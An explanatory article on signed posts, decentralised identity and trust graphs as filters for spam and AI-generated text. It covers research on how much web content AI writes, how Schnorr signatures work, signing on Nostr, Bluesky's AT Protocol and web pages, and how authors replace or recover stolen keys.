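# Signed content and decentralised identity as filters for spam and AI-generated junk

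## What problem are signed posts and trust graphs meant to solve?

Signed content is any published item, such as a blog post or a photograph, that carries a digital signature, a short string that only the holder of a secret key can make for that exact item and that anyone can check. Decentralised identity gives people lasting names that they control and no platform can take away. Software companies have signed their updates for decades, and web browsers check a signature every time they open a secure site. More recently, some developers, bloggers and researchers have proposed using signatures to help readers find writing worth their time. Authors would sign what they publish, readers would mark which keys they trust, and software would rank posts by how closely an author's key connects to the reader's own.

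The proposal is a response to large language models, programs that produce fluent text on request at almost no cost. Junk, meaning content too low in value for readers to want to see, is much older than these models, but until recently much of it was easy to recognize.

### Why effort worked as a filter

Writing a competent page of prose used to take time, which gave readers a clue to its quality before they weighed its claims. The economist Michael Spence gave the general account of such clues in 1973. A demanding act reveals quality when good candidates find it easier than bad ones do. Suppose a letter tailored to a particular job takes a capable programmer half an hour and a weak one most of a day. If only the capable one finds the letter worth writing, an employer who receives it learns something about the writer. If both can produce the letter in five seconds, the employer can't use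 it to tell them apart.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied how language models affected written job applications on Freelancer.com, where employers post coding jobs and workers apply with a short proposal and a price. They scored how closely each proposal fitted the job and measured effort by using click data to time how long the worker spent on it. Before language models spread, employers treated a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored as worth the same as a $26 lower bid, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring was a useful signal because it predicted effort, which in turn predicted whether the worker finished the job. After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring stopped predicting whether a hired worker would finish. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the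 better-tailored ones tended to have taken less effort.

To estimate the loss, Galdin and Silbert simulated the older market with uninformative proposals. The most able fifth of workers won 19% fewer jobs, and the least able fifth won 14% more. These results are simulated, not observed, but they give a sense of how much the proposals had helped employers identify able workers.

Employers then began to rely less on the text of an application and more on the record of whoever sent it. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied more than five million applications on the same site around April 2023, when it launched the AI tool. The correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, so workers who still tailored their own letters got less credit for doing so. Meanwhile, the correlation between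 replies and a worker's reputation score, which summarises past work on the site, rose by 22%.

Signed posts and trust graphs would extend this reliance on reputation to all online writing, and the Freelancer.com evidence gives two reasons for caution. Cui and colleagues note that the shift may favour established workers over newcomers. Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything visible about a worker besides the proposal and price, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Employers may have replaced a good clue that had become easy to fake with a poor one that was harder to fake. Hiring is an imperfect guide to reading, because a reader can abandon a bad article after a paragraph, while an employer can't as easily abandon a half-built website.

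### How much online text models now write

The most careful estimate for the web as a whole comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that regularly copies the public web, and estimated that in August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that a model had written or edited. They ran one detector on every page and a second, of a different type, on the English ones. To measure how often each detector wrongly flags human writing, they used pages from before 2022, which almost certainly contain no model-written text. To measure how often it misses model-written text, they used collections of text with known authorship. They then corrected the raw counts for both kinds of error. The share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 a year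 in the previous two years.

Their figure for English pages alone is 32.8%. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) got 10% in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, which used a version of the same main detector on 10,000 English pages from the same archive a month earlier.

The 10% is a raw count of flagged pages with no correction for misses, but for misses alone to explain this large gap, the detector would have to overlook about seven in ten model-written pages. That seems unlikely, because Pew Research Center, which published the 10% figure, also ran a stronger commercial detector on some 62,000 pages and got roughly similar totals. Different settings probably account for some of the rest. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with very little text, and at the threshold they chose, the detector flagged 4.5% of old English-only pages, against about 1% at Pew's. An estimate of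 between a tenth and a third of English pages is about as precise as the evidence allows.

The AI-written share is much higher among newer pages, since a page from 2015 is very unlikely to have been written by a chatbot. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship in 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, though only 10 to 15% of pages carry a date. In *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, the marketing agency Graphite estimates that AI writes about half of new English articles, a share that has not grown since early 2025. These figures leave out most social media, where the share seems to vary widely. Sarah Gilbert (2026), in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, cites estimates of up to 40% for LinkedIn and about 5% for Reddit and Wikipedia, and credits volunteer moderators with part of the difference.

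None of these figures is an estimate of junk. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether false statements became more common in months when a larger share of new web pages was model-written, and found no significant link. It did find that model-written pages were more similar to one another in content and far more cheerful. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) compared LinkedIn posts by the same author. Each increase of 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale of AI involvement went with about 1.5% more reactions and comments, mostly because such posts were longer and contained fewer links. A feed that ranks by engagement will, if anything, slightly favour posts with more AI involvement.

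### Text, origin and provenance

Spam filters, search engines and social feeds can select what to show based on a text's content, origin or provenance. Origin is the server, domain or platform that delivered the text. Provenance is the checkable record of which key signed the text and which other keys vouch for that key.

Judging the text is getting harder for both people and software. Gilbert moderates AskHistorians, a Reddit forum that removes answers that aren't in-depth. Its moderators used to assess expertise, and now they also have to assess whether the writer is human. They have banned real people by mistake. Members also accuse each other of using AI, and in one case they accused a famous historian with a long record on the forum. The accusations fall more often on people who learned English as a second language and on people with disabilities. A journalist's report led the organisers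 of the Caine Prize for African Writing to open a review of its winner in October 2026. According to the report, a commercial detector had marked almost the whole story as AI-written. The author denies using AI.

The best detectors are more accurate than such stories suggest. When Visokay and colleagues ran a leading commercial one on 20,100 pages from before 2022, it wrongly flagged two. It also missed about three in ten model-written texts in languages other than English. But even a perfect detector would show only whether a model wrote a text, while readers want to know whether it is worth reading. In *Modeling trust on the AI-slop web* (2026), Judith van Stegeren, a machine-learning engineer who researches software tools for clients, writes that model-written pages look authoritative, and that she usually has to spend time reading one closely before she can tell that it is worthless.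 She has tried handing the job to language models, but they will produce a "critical review" of a product from nothing but marketing pages.

A page's origin is still some evidence of whether a person wrote it. Visokay and colleagues estimate that models contributed to about 6% of pages on .gov and .edu domains, against 29.5% on .com. The share is 11.6% for the best-connected domains on the web and 27.5% for the least connected. Yet a filter that favoured well-connected domains would hide the small sites that hold most of the web's pages, such as those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a Louisville dog-walking service in the sample, and most of those pages are still human work. Filtering by domain is also too coarse for large platforms, where one domain covers thousands of unrelated authors. Van Stegeren ran into this with Kagi, a subscription search engine that lets users promote or demote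 domains. She wanted to promote one writer, but promoting Substack or GitHub promotes everyone on it.

Provenance attaches the judgement to the author's key, wherever the text happens to appear.

### One post, from key to feed

Suppose Ines writes about restoring old bicycles. Her publishing software has made her a key pair, which consists of a secret private key for signing and a matching public key that anyone may have. When she publishes a post, the software uses the private key and the exact text to produce a digital signature. The post goes out with that signature and her decentralised identifier (DID), a lasting name she controls that points to her current public keys. The DID stays the same if she changes blog host or replaces a key. She may keep the private key on her own devices or leave it with a hosting service that signs for her, a choice known as custody.

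Tom's reading app picks up a copy of the post, which can come from Ines's site or from a stranger's server. The app looks up the DID, fetches the public key and checks the signature against the text. If anyone has changed even a comma, the check fails.

After the check passes, the app must rank the post in Tom's feed. It uses a trust graph, a network of keys linked by follows, vouches or ratings. Tom's own key is the seed, which the ranking treats as trusted from the start. Tom follows Ravi, and Ravi has vouched for Ines, so a short path leads from Tom to her. The app uses such paths, and perhaps the past activity of Ines's key, to calculate a reputation score for the key, and it places her post near the top.

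In the same hour, a thousand other posts arrive with valid signatures from keys that somebody created that morning. Neither the people Tom trusts nor the people they trust link to any of those keys, so the app leaves the posts at the bottom or drops them, without examining the wording of any post.

### Four questions that people run together

Calling Ines's post "verified" tends to blur four different questions: which key signed it, who holds that key, whether a person wrote it, and whether it is any good.

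A valid signature shows only which key signed a post. The signer might be Ines, her hosting company, or a thief who copied the key from her laptop, and the signature would be valid in each case. A signature also doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote the text. If Ines signed a two-thousand-word chatbot article on bottom brackets, Tom's app would accept it just as it accepted her own work. A signed post can also be wrong, even if a person wrote it.

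Even specialists confuse the question of who signed a text with the question of whether a human wrote it. Dolezal and colleagues suggest "cryptographically verifying human provenance" and rewarding verified human origin in search rankings. Cryptography can verify which key signed a text, but the signature looks the same whether a person or a program wrote it, so showing that a human did requires further evidence.

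Whether a person wrote a post is also a separate question from whether the post is good, and readers differ in which matters more to them. Someone who joins a forum for company may feel cheated by a flawless answer from a machine, while someone trying to remove a seized bike pedal mostly wants instructions that work.

Provenance can help people find good writing, but only indirectly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, gives a parallel example. Software can prove that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it is raining in New York. Still, the trustworthiness of the website is often a strong proxy for the trustworthiness of the report. In the same way, a signature ties a post to a key, and readers have to judge the post by what they know about the key.

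### The advocates' case

Gordon Brander made the fullest argument for signing posts in Squishy Computer's *LLMs break the internet. Signing everything fixes it*, written when GPT-4 cost six cents per thousand tokens, or by his arithmetic about eight thousandths of a cent per word. At that price, he argued, anyone can fake the social proof people rely on online, such as busy comment threads, familiar voices and apparent consensus. Nobody can fake a signature without the key. The web already uses signatures, as the lock icon in a browser indicates, but they belong to servers and verify only the website, not the people writing on it.

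Brander thinks that platforms cannot fix this centrally. He borrows a principle from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby that a controller needs at least as many possible responses as the system it controls has possible states. One company's moderators face millions of people and, now, machines that can increase the variety at will. Corporate networks met a similar limit when they relied on a firewall around trusted machines, and their engineers responded by checking each user and device individually. Brander wants the same for publishing. Friends exchange keys and vouch for the keys of their own friends, which gives a dependable circle of perhaps 150 people. Beyond that size, people rely on reputation instead of personal trust. A key with years of good conduct behind it is valuable, so its holder has a reason to keep behaving well, even under a pseudonym. Other people can also attach signed labels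 to a key, such as "spam", and each reader decides whose labels to trust.

Brander concedes that keys and reputations may not show whether an account is a bot, but he holds that "they prove trustworthiness, and that's what matters". If he is right, readers don't need detectors to keep up with models, and a model that reliably publishes useful work can earn a following as a person can. He was building Noosphere, a protocol for people and AIs to think together, on this principle. The incentive to protect a reputation depends on a key with a good reputation being hard to replace. Because new keys are free, the scheme has to give strangers very little credit at first, so honest newcomers start with no more credit than spammers.

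Van Stegeren's version is more modest and in some ways more persuasive, because she is building it to solve a problem she has at work. She writes that putting text online is "no longer proof-of-work", and she needs quick, sound answers to questions such as whether a given Python library is mature enough to use. She already knows a few hundred people whose judgement she trusts, mostly independent bloggers. She plans a search engine that scores a page by whether those bloggers link to it, directly or through others they link to. The idea comes from PGP, an encryption program whose users sign one another's keys to confirm who owns them. PGP never spread far beyond security specialists, which she attributes to poor usability. She replaces "A signed B's key" with a link that already exists, "A's list of recommended blogs includes B's".

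Her design needs no signatures, because the graph is used for ranking and a web address identifies the author in place of a key. That may be enough for a blogger with a personal domain. Signing is useful when an author publishes on a shared platform, moves between hosts, or has posts that circulate as copies, since the address then no longer identifies the writer.

Van Stegeren grants that a link is only a weak proxy for endorsement, and people link to things for many reasons. A deliberate vouch is stronger, but it can go out of date. Ravi vouched for Ines because of the posts she had written up to then. If she hands the blog over to a chatbot next month, Tom's app will keep placing her near the top until Ravi, or someone else on the path, notices and withdraws their vouch.

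## What does a digital signature on a post prove?

Ravi vouched for Ines's key, which helps Tom only if his app can reliably tell which posts came from that key. Ines's publishing software first serialises the post, turning the text and details such as the date into one exact sequence of bytes. It then runs those bytes through a hash function, usually SHA-256, which reduces an input of any length to a 32-byte string called a hash. Changing one letter of the post gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. The software signs the hash with Ines's private key. Tom's app serialises and hashes the post again, then uses her public key to check the signature against the result.

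### The arithmetic

The Schnorr signature is among the simplest schemes to follow. NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard*, from the US agency that sets technical standards, explains it as a conversation. A prover knows a secret number x and wants to convince a checker of this without revealing x. Both know a number g and the value P = g^x. They work in a number system where raising g to a power is easy but nobody has a practical way to get from P back to x. In one common form, the conversation goes like this:

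1. The prover picks a fresh random number k and sends R = g^k.
2. The checker replies with a random number e, the challenge.
3. The prover sends s = k + e·x, and the checker tests whether g^s = R·P^e.

The test succeeds because g^(k + e·x) equals g^k multiplied by (g^x)^e. The checker learns nothing about x from s, because the random k masks x.

Ines has no checker to send her a challenge when she publishes a post, so her software computes the challenge e itself, as the hash of R, P and the post. The signature is the pair (R, s). A forger who knew e before choosing R could pick any s and work out an R to fit, without knowing x. Hashing R into e prevents this, since changing R changes e. *Schnorr Signatures for secp256k1* (Wuille, Nick and Ruffing, 2020) includes the public key P in the hash because otherwise a third party could convert a signature under one key into a valid signature under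 a related key.

In an example with small numbers, multiplication is modulo 23, so only the remainder after dividing by 23 is kept, and g = 2. Since 2^11 = 2048 leaves a remainder of 1, the powers of 2 repeat every eleven steps, so arithmetic on exponents is modulo 11. Ines's private key is x = 7. Her public key is 2^7 = 128, which leaves P = 13. To sign a post, her software picks k = 3, which gives R = 2^3 = 8. If the hash gives e = 5, then s = 3 + 5·7 = 38, which leaves 5 modulo 11, and the signature is (8, 5).

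Tom's app computes the left side as 2^5 = 32, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 23. For the right side, 13^5 leaves 4, and 8·4 = 32 also leaves 9. The two sides match, so the signature is valid.

If someone changes "loosen the bolt" to "loosen the belt", the hash changes, say to e = 6. The left side is still 9, but the right side is now 8·13^6, which leaves 2, so the check fails. To make the altered post pass, the attacker needs an s that fits the new challenge, and computing one requires the private key. In this toy system, an attacker could find the key by trying eleven powers, and one altered post in eleven would pass by luck. Nostr, an open protocol for social networks, uses an elliptic curve called secp256k1, which offers about 10^77 possible values. In the standard, the curve's operation is written as addition, so the test becomes s·G = R + e·P, but the logic is the same.

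The random number k has to be new for each signature. If Ines's software reused k = 3 for a second post with e = 6, it would publish s = 3 + 42 = 45, which is 1 modulo 11. Anyone could then subtract the two signatures to find her private key, x. The s values differ by 1 − 5 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11, and the challenges differ by 1, so x = 7. To avoid this, Wuille and colleagues derive k from the private key, the message and, preferably, some fresh randomness.

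Cryptographers call a signature scheme unforgeable if an attacker who has the public key, a message and its signature has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on a different message (Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, 2025, *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*). Schnorr signatures meet a stronger definition, which lets the attacker first obtain signatures on any messages they choose. The proof assumes that working back from the public key P to the private key x is hard, and it treats the hash as a perfectly random function.

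### Signed posts on Nostr and the AT Protocol

Nostr users' apps send posts to independent servers called relays. Nostr's *Basic protocol flow description* defines a single type of object, the event, which can be a post, a profile or something else. To make one, the app writes a list containing the author's public key, the time, a number for the kind of event, any tags and the text. The rules fix every detail that could vary between programs, including the character encoding (UTF-8), the absence of spaces between fields and the seven characters that the app must write in a special way. The SHA-256 hash of this list is the event's identifier, which the app signs with a Schnorr signature.

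A relay can refuse to carry Ines's posts but can't edit them without detection. The signature also covers a post's tags, including the one a reply uses to identify the post it answers. If someone changes that tag to move Ines's "Yes, absolutely" under a different question, the signature check fails.

The AT Protocol, which the social network Bluesky developed, signs all of an account's records together instead of signing each post. *Authenticated Transfer* (Holmgren and Newbold, 2026) describes a repository that holds the account's current records, such as its posts. Software hashes each record and arranges the hashes in a tree, where each node contains the hashes of the nodes below it. The hash at the top, called the root, therefore depends on every record. The account's key then signs a short object called a commit, which contains the root, the account's DID and a revision marker that must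 increase with each commit. Editing one post changes its hash and every hash above it, so the account needs a new commit.

To check a single post, Tom's app needs the post, the commit and the nodes between them. The tree branches about four ways at each level, so in an account with 10,000 records the path is about seven nodes long. The commit doesn't identify the key that signed it, so the app looks up the DID to find the account's current key.

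Anyone who saves a Nostr event can check its signature years later without any other data, because the event includes the public key. An AT repository contains no trace of deleted posts, and an account that changes its key must sign a new commit even if no post has changed. To show that Ines once published a post she has since deleted, a reader needs the old commit, the path through the tree and the public key that was current then.

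The AT Protocol uses ECDSA, a signature scheme related to Schnorr. With ECDSA, someone without the private key can turn one valid signature into another on the same message. This could confuse software by producing two versions of one commit with different hashes, so the protocol accepts only one of the two signatures.

### Web pages and harmless changes

Nostr and AT apps control how they store posts, but web pages pass through many programs that rewrite them. WordPress turns straight quotation marks into curly ones, Google Docs turns double hyphens into long dashes, and copying and pasting can add invisible characters. Readers don't notice these changes, but each one alters the bytes and breaks the signature. Signing schemes therefore convert a text to a standard form before hashing it, a step called canonicalisation.

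HTMLTrust, a proposal by the engineer Jason Grey for signing sections of web pages, standardises the text in eight steps before signing it. These include making spaces, quotation marks, dashes and ellipses uniform and removing invisible characters, except where they carry meaning, as one does in Persian. The software then hashes the result and uses the Ed25519 scheme to sign a string made of that hash, the site's domain, the signing time and a hash of the author's stated claims.

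Even so, HTMLTrust is known to reject some correct signatures. Its browser extension reads a page after the page's scripts have run, and one popular website theme uses a script to add a "Copy" button to every code block. The word "Copy" then sits inside the signed text, so the browser reports the signature as invalid. Changing the extension to check the page as the server first sent it would fix this.

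If the rules ignore too much, the signature won't detect real changes. One of the standard conversions in HTMLTrust's first step turns superscripts into ordinary digits, so "10²" and "102" give the same hash. The signature also covered only a page's words, not its link addresses. An intruder on Ines's site could leave her sentence recommending a brake cable unchanged and point the link at a fraudulent shop. After a security review, jt55401 listed signing link and image addresses among the tasks in *Align Hugo signer with canonical protocol decisions*.

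The small web browser Dillo has a simpler design, in which authors sign a page's exact bytes and put the signature in a separate file. Signing the exact bytes avoids the problem of a hash that ignores too much, but the signature doesn't cover the style sheet, a separate file that controls how the page looks. In Dillo's example, a page contains the sentence "I don't accept the contract", and a style sheet hides the word "don't" without invalidating the signature. Dillo's remedy lets readers view the signed file without outside resources, though the author could still hide words with styling inside the signed file.

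The designs also handle copies differently. Dillo's proposal aims to keep a page checkable when it moves to another server, for instance after its author loses the domain. HTMLTrust ties the signature to the domain that serves the page, so a faithful copy elsewhere fails the check. This removes much of the benefit of signing posts that circulate as copies. HTMLTrust is also at an early stage, and Grey's *About HTMLTrust* lists a formal proposal to the web's standards body and a standard canonicalisation method as still to be done.

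### What larger signatures would cost

Elliptic-curve signatures are very small, but a large quantum computer would break them. NIST has published replacements that should withstand quantum computers. ML-DSA follows the same pattern of commitment, challenge and response as Schnorr but is based on lattices. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions. Both have much longer signatures, as the table shows for a 200-byte post (about 200 English characters).

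| Scheme | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Signature length compared with the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 | 64 | 0.3 times |
| Schnorr on secp256k1 | 32 | 64 | 0.3 times |
| ML-DSA, smallest version | 1,312 | 2,420 | 12 times |
| ML-DSA, largest version | 2,592 | 4,627 | 23 times |
| SLH-DSA, smallest signature | 32 | 7,856 | 39 times |
| SLH-DSA, fast version at the same security level | 32 | 17,088 | 85 times |

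Open Quantum Safe's *ML-DSA* and Project Eleven's *PQ Crypto Registry* give the ML-DSA sizes, and NIST's *Stateless Hash-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024) gives the SLH-DSA sizes. A network that carries a million such posts a day now handles 200 megabytes of text and 64 megabytes of signatures. The signatures would grow to 2.4 gigabytes with the smallest ML-DSA signatures and 7.9 gigabytes with the smallest SLH-DSA signatures.

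Switching to ML-DSA would add more data to Nostr than to the AT Protocol. Each Nostr event includes both the public key and the signature, written with two characters per byte. Together they take 192 characters today and would take 7,464 with the smallest version of ML-DSA. An archive of one author's 10,000 posts would hold 24 megabytes of signatures. The same archive on the AT Protocol needs only one signature, because the latest commit covers every record, although each new post is still sent with a new commit unless the host groups several posts into one.

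SLH-DSA seems a poor fit for short posts. In a 2025 presentation, NIST described even its smallest signatures as "too large for many applications" and said one takes about 0.2 seconds to make. Moody and Dang (2026), in *Additional SLH-DSA Parameter Sets for Limited Signature Use Cases*, propose shorter signatures for keys that sign no more than 2^24 times, or about 16.8 million. Someone posting a hundred times a day would take about 460 years to reach that limit. But the shorter signatures are meant for software updates and certificates, and the draft does not approve them for general use. If a signed social network had to change schemes soon, ML-DSA would be the likelier choice.

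### These bytes, this key

A valid signature proves that someone able to use the private key signed these exact bytes or, if the software converts text to a standard form before signing (canonicalisation), a text with the same standard form. NIST uses "verification" for the mathematical check alone. "Validation" also requires other assurances, such as evidence that the supposed signer has the private key.

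This proof is narrow, but Tom can pass it on, which he cannot do with a platform's own records. He can give Ines's signed post to a stranger, who can check it without trusting Tom or any server, unlike a screenshot, which Tom could have faked. Ines can disown the post only by saying that someone else used her key, which is more plausible if a hosting service holds the key.

The signature doesn't show who Ines is, whether she wrote the post or whether the post is right. HTMLTrust lets authors sign a statement such as "human-only", but Grey calls this an assertion "though not a proof" in *Frequently Asked Questions*. A signed false statement is still useful evidence, whether it is about authorship or bicycles, because readers who discover the lie can hold it against the key.

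A signature also doesn't prove when the author wrote or signed the post. Ines's software fills in the date, and she can set it to any day. She could sign a post today, date it 2019 and appear to have predicted the pandemic. Some networks limit this a little. A Nostr relay may reject an event dated too far from the present, though another relay may accept it. AT software should ignore commits dated in the future, but a post inside a commit can still carry an old date.

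### Copying and re-signing

Nobody can move Ines's signature from one post to another, because the challenge depends on the text. PGP users worried about this often enough that *The comp.security.pgp FAQ* has an entry on it. Copying the text without the signature is much easier, and Fairoze and colleagues call it trivial to detach a signature that accompanies a file. Suppose Viktor copies Ines's guide to bottom brackets, deletes her signature and signs the text with his own key. His signature is as valid as hers, and it correctly shows that his key signed those words.

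A trust graph helps if Viktor's key is unknown, since Tom's app would rank his copy far below the original. It helps much less if Viktor runs a popular account that many of Tom's friends follow. His copy may then rank above the original, and he would get the credit for Ines's work.

Vouching for texts instead of keys can make this worse. HTMLTrust lets third parties endorse an article, and in the example in Grey's *System Architecture*, the endorsement names only the article's hash. Viktor's identical copy has the same hash, so an endorsement of Ines's guide would apply equally to his copy. An endorsement that named both the hash and the author's key would avoid this. HTMLTrust also computes a second kind of hash that is similar for similar texts. It can help software find slightly altered copies, but it doesn't show which version came first.

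For that, authors need a clock they don't control. Ines can send the hash of her guide, without the text, to a timestamp authority, a service that adds the current time and signs both. The signature shows that the text existed by that time, and Ines can't backdate it unless the authority cooperates or loses control of its key. GrabzIt's *Verifying the integrity and time an archived capture was created* describes timestamping for saved web pages, which lets customers show a court when they saved them. Nostr has an optional extension for OpenTimestamps, a system that records hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain, so its users don't have to trust one company's clock.

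A timestamp shows only that a text existed by a certain date. To show that she signed it no earlier than a certain day, Ines can include something nobody could have predicted, such as that morning's lottery numbers. HTMLTrust's *Use Cases* goes too far in claiming that "timestamped signatures establish priority of discovery", because the author's own software supplies the signing time. An independent timestamp would show that a researcher had the result by a certain date, but someone else could have had it earlier and kept quiet.

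If Ines gets a timestamp before she publishes, Viktor can't get an earlier one unless he saw her draft. Tom's app can compare the timestamps only if it has found both versions, because Viktor's copy contains nothing that leads back to hers.

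## How does an author keep a key, replace it and recover from theft?

Viktor could do far more harm with Ines's private key than with a copy of her guide. Ravi's vouch attaches to her key, or to the identifier that points to it, so whoever can sign as Ines gets the standing she has earned. If she loses the key and can't replace it, she loses that standing. Identity systems differ in how they handle a lost key, a stolen key, and an author's move to another host.

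### When the key is the identity

On Nostr, an account's identity is its public key. Ines can change host and keep her identity, because any relay can carry her posts and readers can check them wherever they find them. But replacing the key creates a new account that nobody follows and Ravi hasn't vouched for. The draft extension *Nostr Key Rotation* starts from the premise that this makes it "impossible to recover from key loss or compromise". Converting the key into a DID doesn't help, because the DID contains the public key, so a true rotation would change the DID. Melvin Carvalho, who is working on such a format, explains this in a message that O'Hare quotes on a mailing list of the web's standards body.

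Suppose a malicious browser extension sends Ines's private key to Viktor. No server records a login, and Ines still has her key, so she notices nothing. Viktor uses the key to sign a post recommending a shop that sells counterfeit brake cables. The signature is valid and Ravi has vouched for Ines, so Tom's app puts the post near the top. Viktor can also replace Ines's profile, change the list of relays where apps look for her posts, sign posts with last year's date, and read private messages that people encrypted to her key.

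When Ines finds out, she signs a warning that someone has stolen her key. Viktor signs a reply with the same key, claiming that the thief wrote the warning. Both signatures are valid. A Nostr user points out in *Suggestion on a method to ensure continuity of your identity* that a thief could also use the old key to introduce a new one, so Ines can't replace her key that way. Instead, she phones Ravi, who knows her voice, and he vouches for her new key. She has to win back her other followers in similar ways, while Viktor can keep posting under the old key indefinitely.

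Several proposals would have authors arrange for a successor key before anything goes wrong. An early tool, described in No BS Bitcoin's *Kind0.io*, let users approve their next public key in advance and timestamp the approval in the Bitcoin blockchain. In November 2025 the Nostr developer staab (2025) proposed adding a single-use migration key. Ines would publish a timestamped commitment to this key in advance. After a theft, she would generate a new main key and use the migration key to sign a statement naming it, and apps would prompt her followers to switch. Because she would generate the new main key only when she needed it, she wouldn't have to keep it safe for years beforehand.

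If Ines never published a commitment, Viktor could publish one himself and move her followers to his own key. staab concedes that this would leave her worse off than today, so the proposal has apps show a migration to the user with some context instead of acting on it automatically.

Apps also have to agree on which commitment came first. An app can use timestamps to order the commitments it has seen, but it may have missed one. For example, Viktor might send his to a relay that never received hers. staab proposes that the whole network use a fixed group of trusted relays, which fits awkwardly with a protocol built to work with unreliable ones. Nostr's creator, fiatjaf, instead suggested a waiting period in which the real owner could find and republish an older commitment. staab replied that this would leave the account's status unresolved just when its owner most needs to be rid of the thief.

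fiatjaf had already objected to an earlier version of the scheme from staab (2025), because apps would have to look up the history of every unfamiliar key. fiatjaf would sooner build tools that help people notice when a friend has changed keys. Even a complete rotation system, in this view, will have users who lose everything and must prove who they are by other means. That is persuasive about total loss. It is less so about theft, where the author may still have a second key that the thief lacks.

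### Names that can change keys

Most Bluesky accounts use did:plc, a type of DID derived from a hash of the account's first entry in a public log. Each entry, called an operation, lists the account's current host, the key that signs its posts, and up to five rotation keys in order of rank. Any rotation key can sign the next operation, but a higher-ranked one can replace that operation within 72 hours.

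Suppose Ines has made her own rotation key, written it on paper and ranked it above the one her host keeps. On Monday at nine, Viktor breaks into the host and copies the host's rotation key. He signs an operation that replaces the signing key, the rotation keys and the host's address with his own. The directory, the server that keeps the log, checks his signature against the rotation keys in the previous operation, finds the host's key among them and accepts the operation. Tom's app looks up Ines's DID, gets Viktor's signing key and treats his posts as hers.

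Ines notices on Tuesday evening. She uses the paper key to sign a replacement operation that follows directly from the last legitimate one and lists new keys and a new host. Her key outranks the one Viktor used, and fewer than 72 hours have passed, so the directory cancels his operation. His posts now fail the check in Tom's app. Her followers and Ravi's vouch are unaffected because they refer to her DID. She needs her own backup of her posts, since the only other copy may be on the server that Viktor broke into.

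If Ines had noticed on Friday, Viktor would have kept the identity. He would also have kept it if he had found the paper, because no key outranks the one written on it. If she only loses the paper, the host can sign an operation that replaces that key.

The directory can't forge an operation without a rotation key, but it sets the order of operations, times the 72 hours and can refuse updates. Bluesky, which built and ran it, announced in 2025 that it would transfer the directory to an independent organisation in Switzerland.

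A simpler type, did:web, uses a domain name as the identifier. For did:web:ines.example, Tom's app downloads a small file from ines.example that lists Ines's current keys. If she loses a key or someone steals it, she edits the file to replace it. She can move to any hosting company as long as she keeps the domain. But anyone who takes over the domain takes over the identity, including a stranger who buys the domain after she forgets to renew it. The basic format also keeps no history, so a reader can't find out which key was current when she signed an old post.

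KERI, a system the engineer Samuel Smith proposed in 2019, defends against theft with pre-rotation. When Ines creates her identity, she publishes her current public key and the hash of her next one, whose private half she keeps offline. To rotate, she reveals the next public key, signs with it, and publishes the hash of the one after. Viktor can sign posts with a stolen current key, but he can't rotate because no key he has matches the published hash, so Ines doesn't need a 72-hour window. If she loses both keys, she can't recover the identity. Independent servers called witnesses keep copies of the key history, so someone would notice if she showed different versions to different people.

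| Design | The author loses the key | A thief copies the key | The author changes host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nostr | The identity is gone | Thief and author can both sign indefinitely | Nothing changes |
| did:plc | Another rotation key installs a new one | A higher-ranked key can undo a takeover within 72 hours | The author signs an operation naming the new host |
| did:web | The author edits the file on the domain | The author edits the file, unless the thief also controls the domain | The author moves the file and keeps the domain |
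| KERI | The next key takes over | The next key takes over, and the thief can't block it | The identifier stays the same |

All four work better for a planned change than for a theft. *Trust Computation for the TrustChain Bilateral Ledger Protocol* (Iftode, 2026) is a draft design for ranking keys by their recorded dealings with one another. An author replaces a key by using the old one to propose a successor and the new one to accept. That suits an author who is replacing a laptop, but a thief with the old key could do the same.

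### Who signs a post on Bluesky

The paper key in the example is optional. By default, a Bluesky user's host holds both the key that signs posts and the rotation keys. When the user logs in and writes a post, the host adds it to the account's repository and signs the new commit. A valid signature on a Bluesky post therefore shows that the host signed it for that account. The host, a rogue employee or an intruder could publish under the user's name without permission.

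This weakens the claim that only the author can publish, though it matters less for filtering than for proof. Tom mostly wants to know that a post came from the account Ravi vouched for, and a competent host's login checks will usually ensure that. Host custody also lets people reset a forgotten password by email, but it makes them dependent on the host. If Ines holds a high-ranked rotation key of her own, she can leave a hostile host without its permission, and if she wants sole control of signing, she can run her own host. If she does neither, she depends on the company much as she would on an ordinary platform.

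### Keeping the key out of reach

Authors who hold their own keys can limit how many programs have access to them. A remote signer, which Nostr users call a bunker, keeps the private key on one device or server and signs posts that other apps send it. A malicious app can still request a harmful signature, but it can't steal the key. Vitor Pamplona noted in a reply to staab that developers already tell Nostr users never to paste a private key into an ordinary app. He wants migration keys kept in specialised "vault" apps too, since many Nostr apps don't check the signatures on posts they receive.

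Security chips give more protection because they sign without releasing the key. Garrett (2026) guesses in *What do we do with keys?* that extracting a key from a TPM, the kind of chip found in most PCs, costs a few tens of thousands of dollars at most. Most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only two kinds of key, RSA-2048 and P-256, a curve from a US government standard. The AT Protocol accepts P-256 keys, but Nostr accepts only secp256k1, so its users need other hardware.

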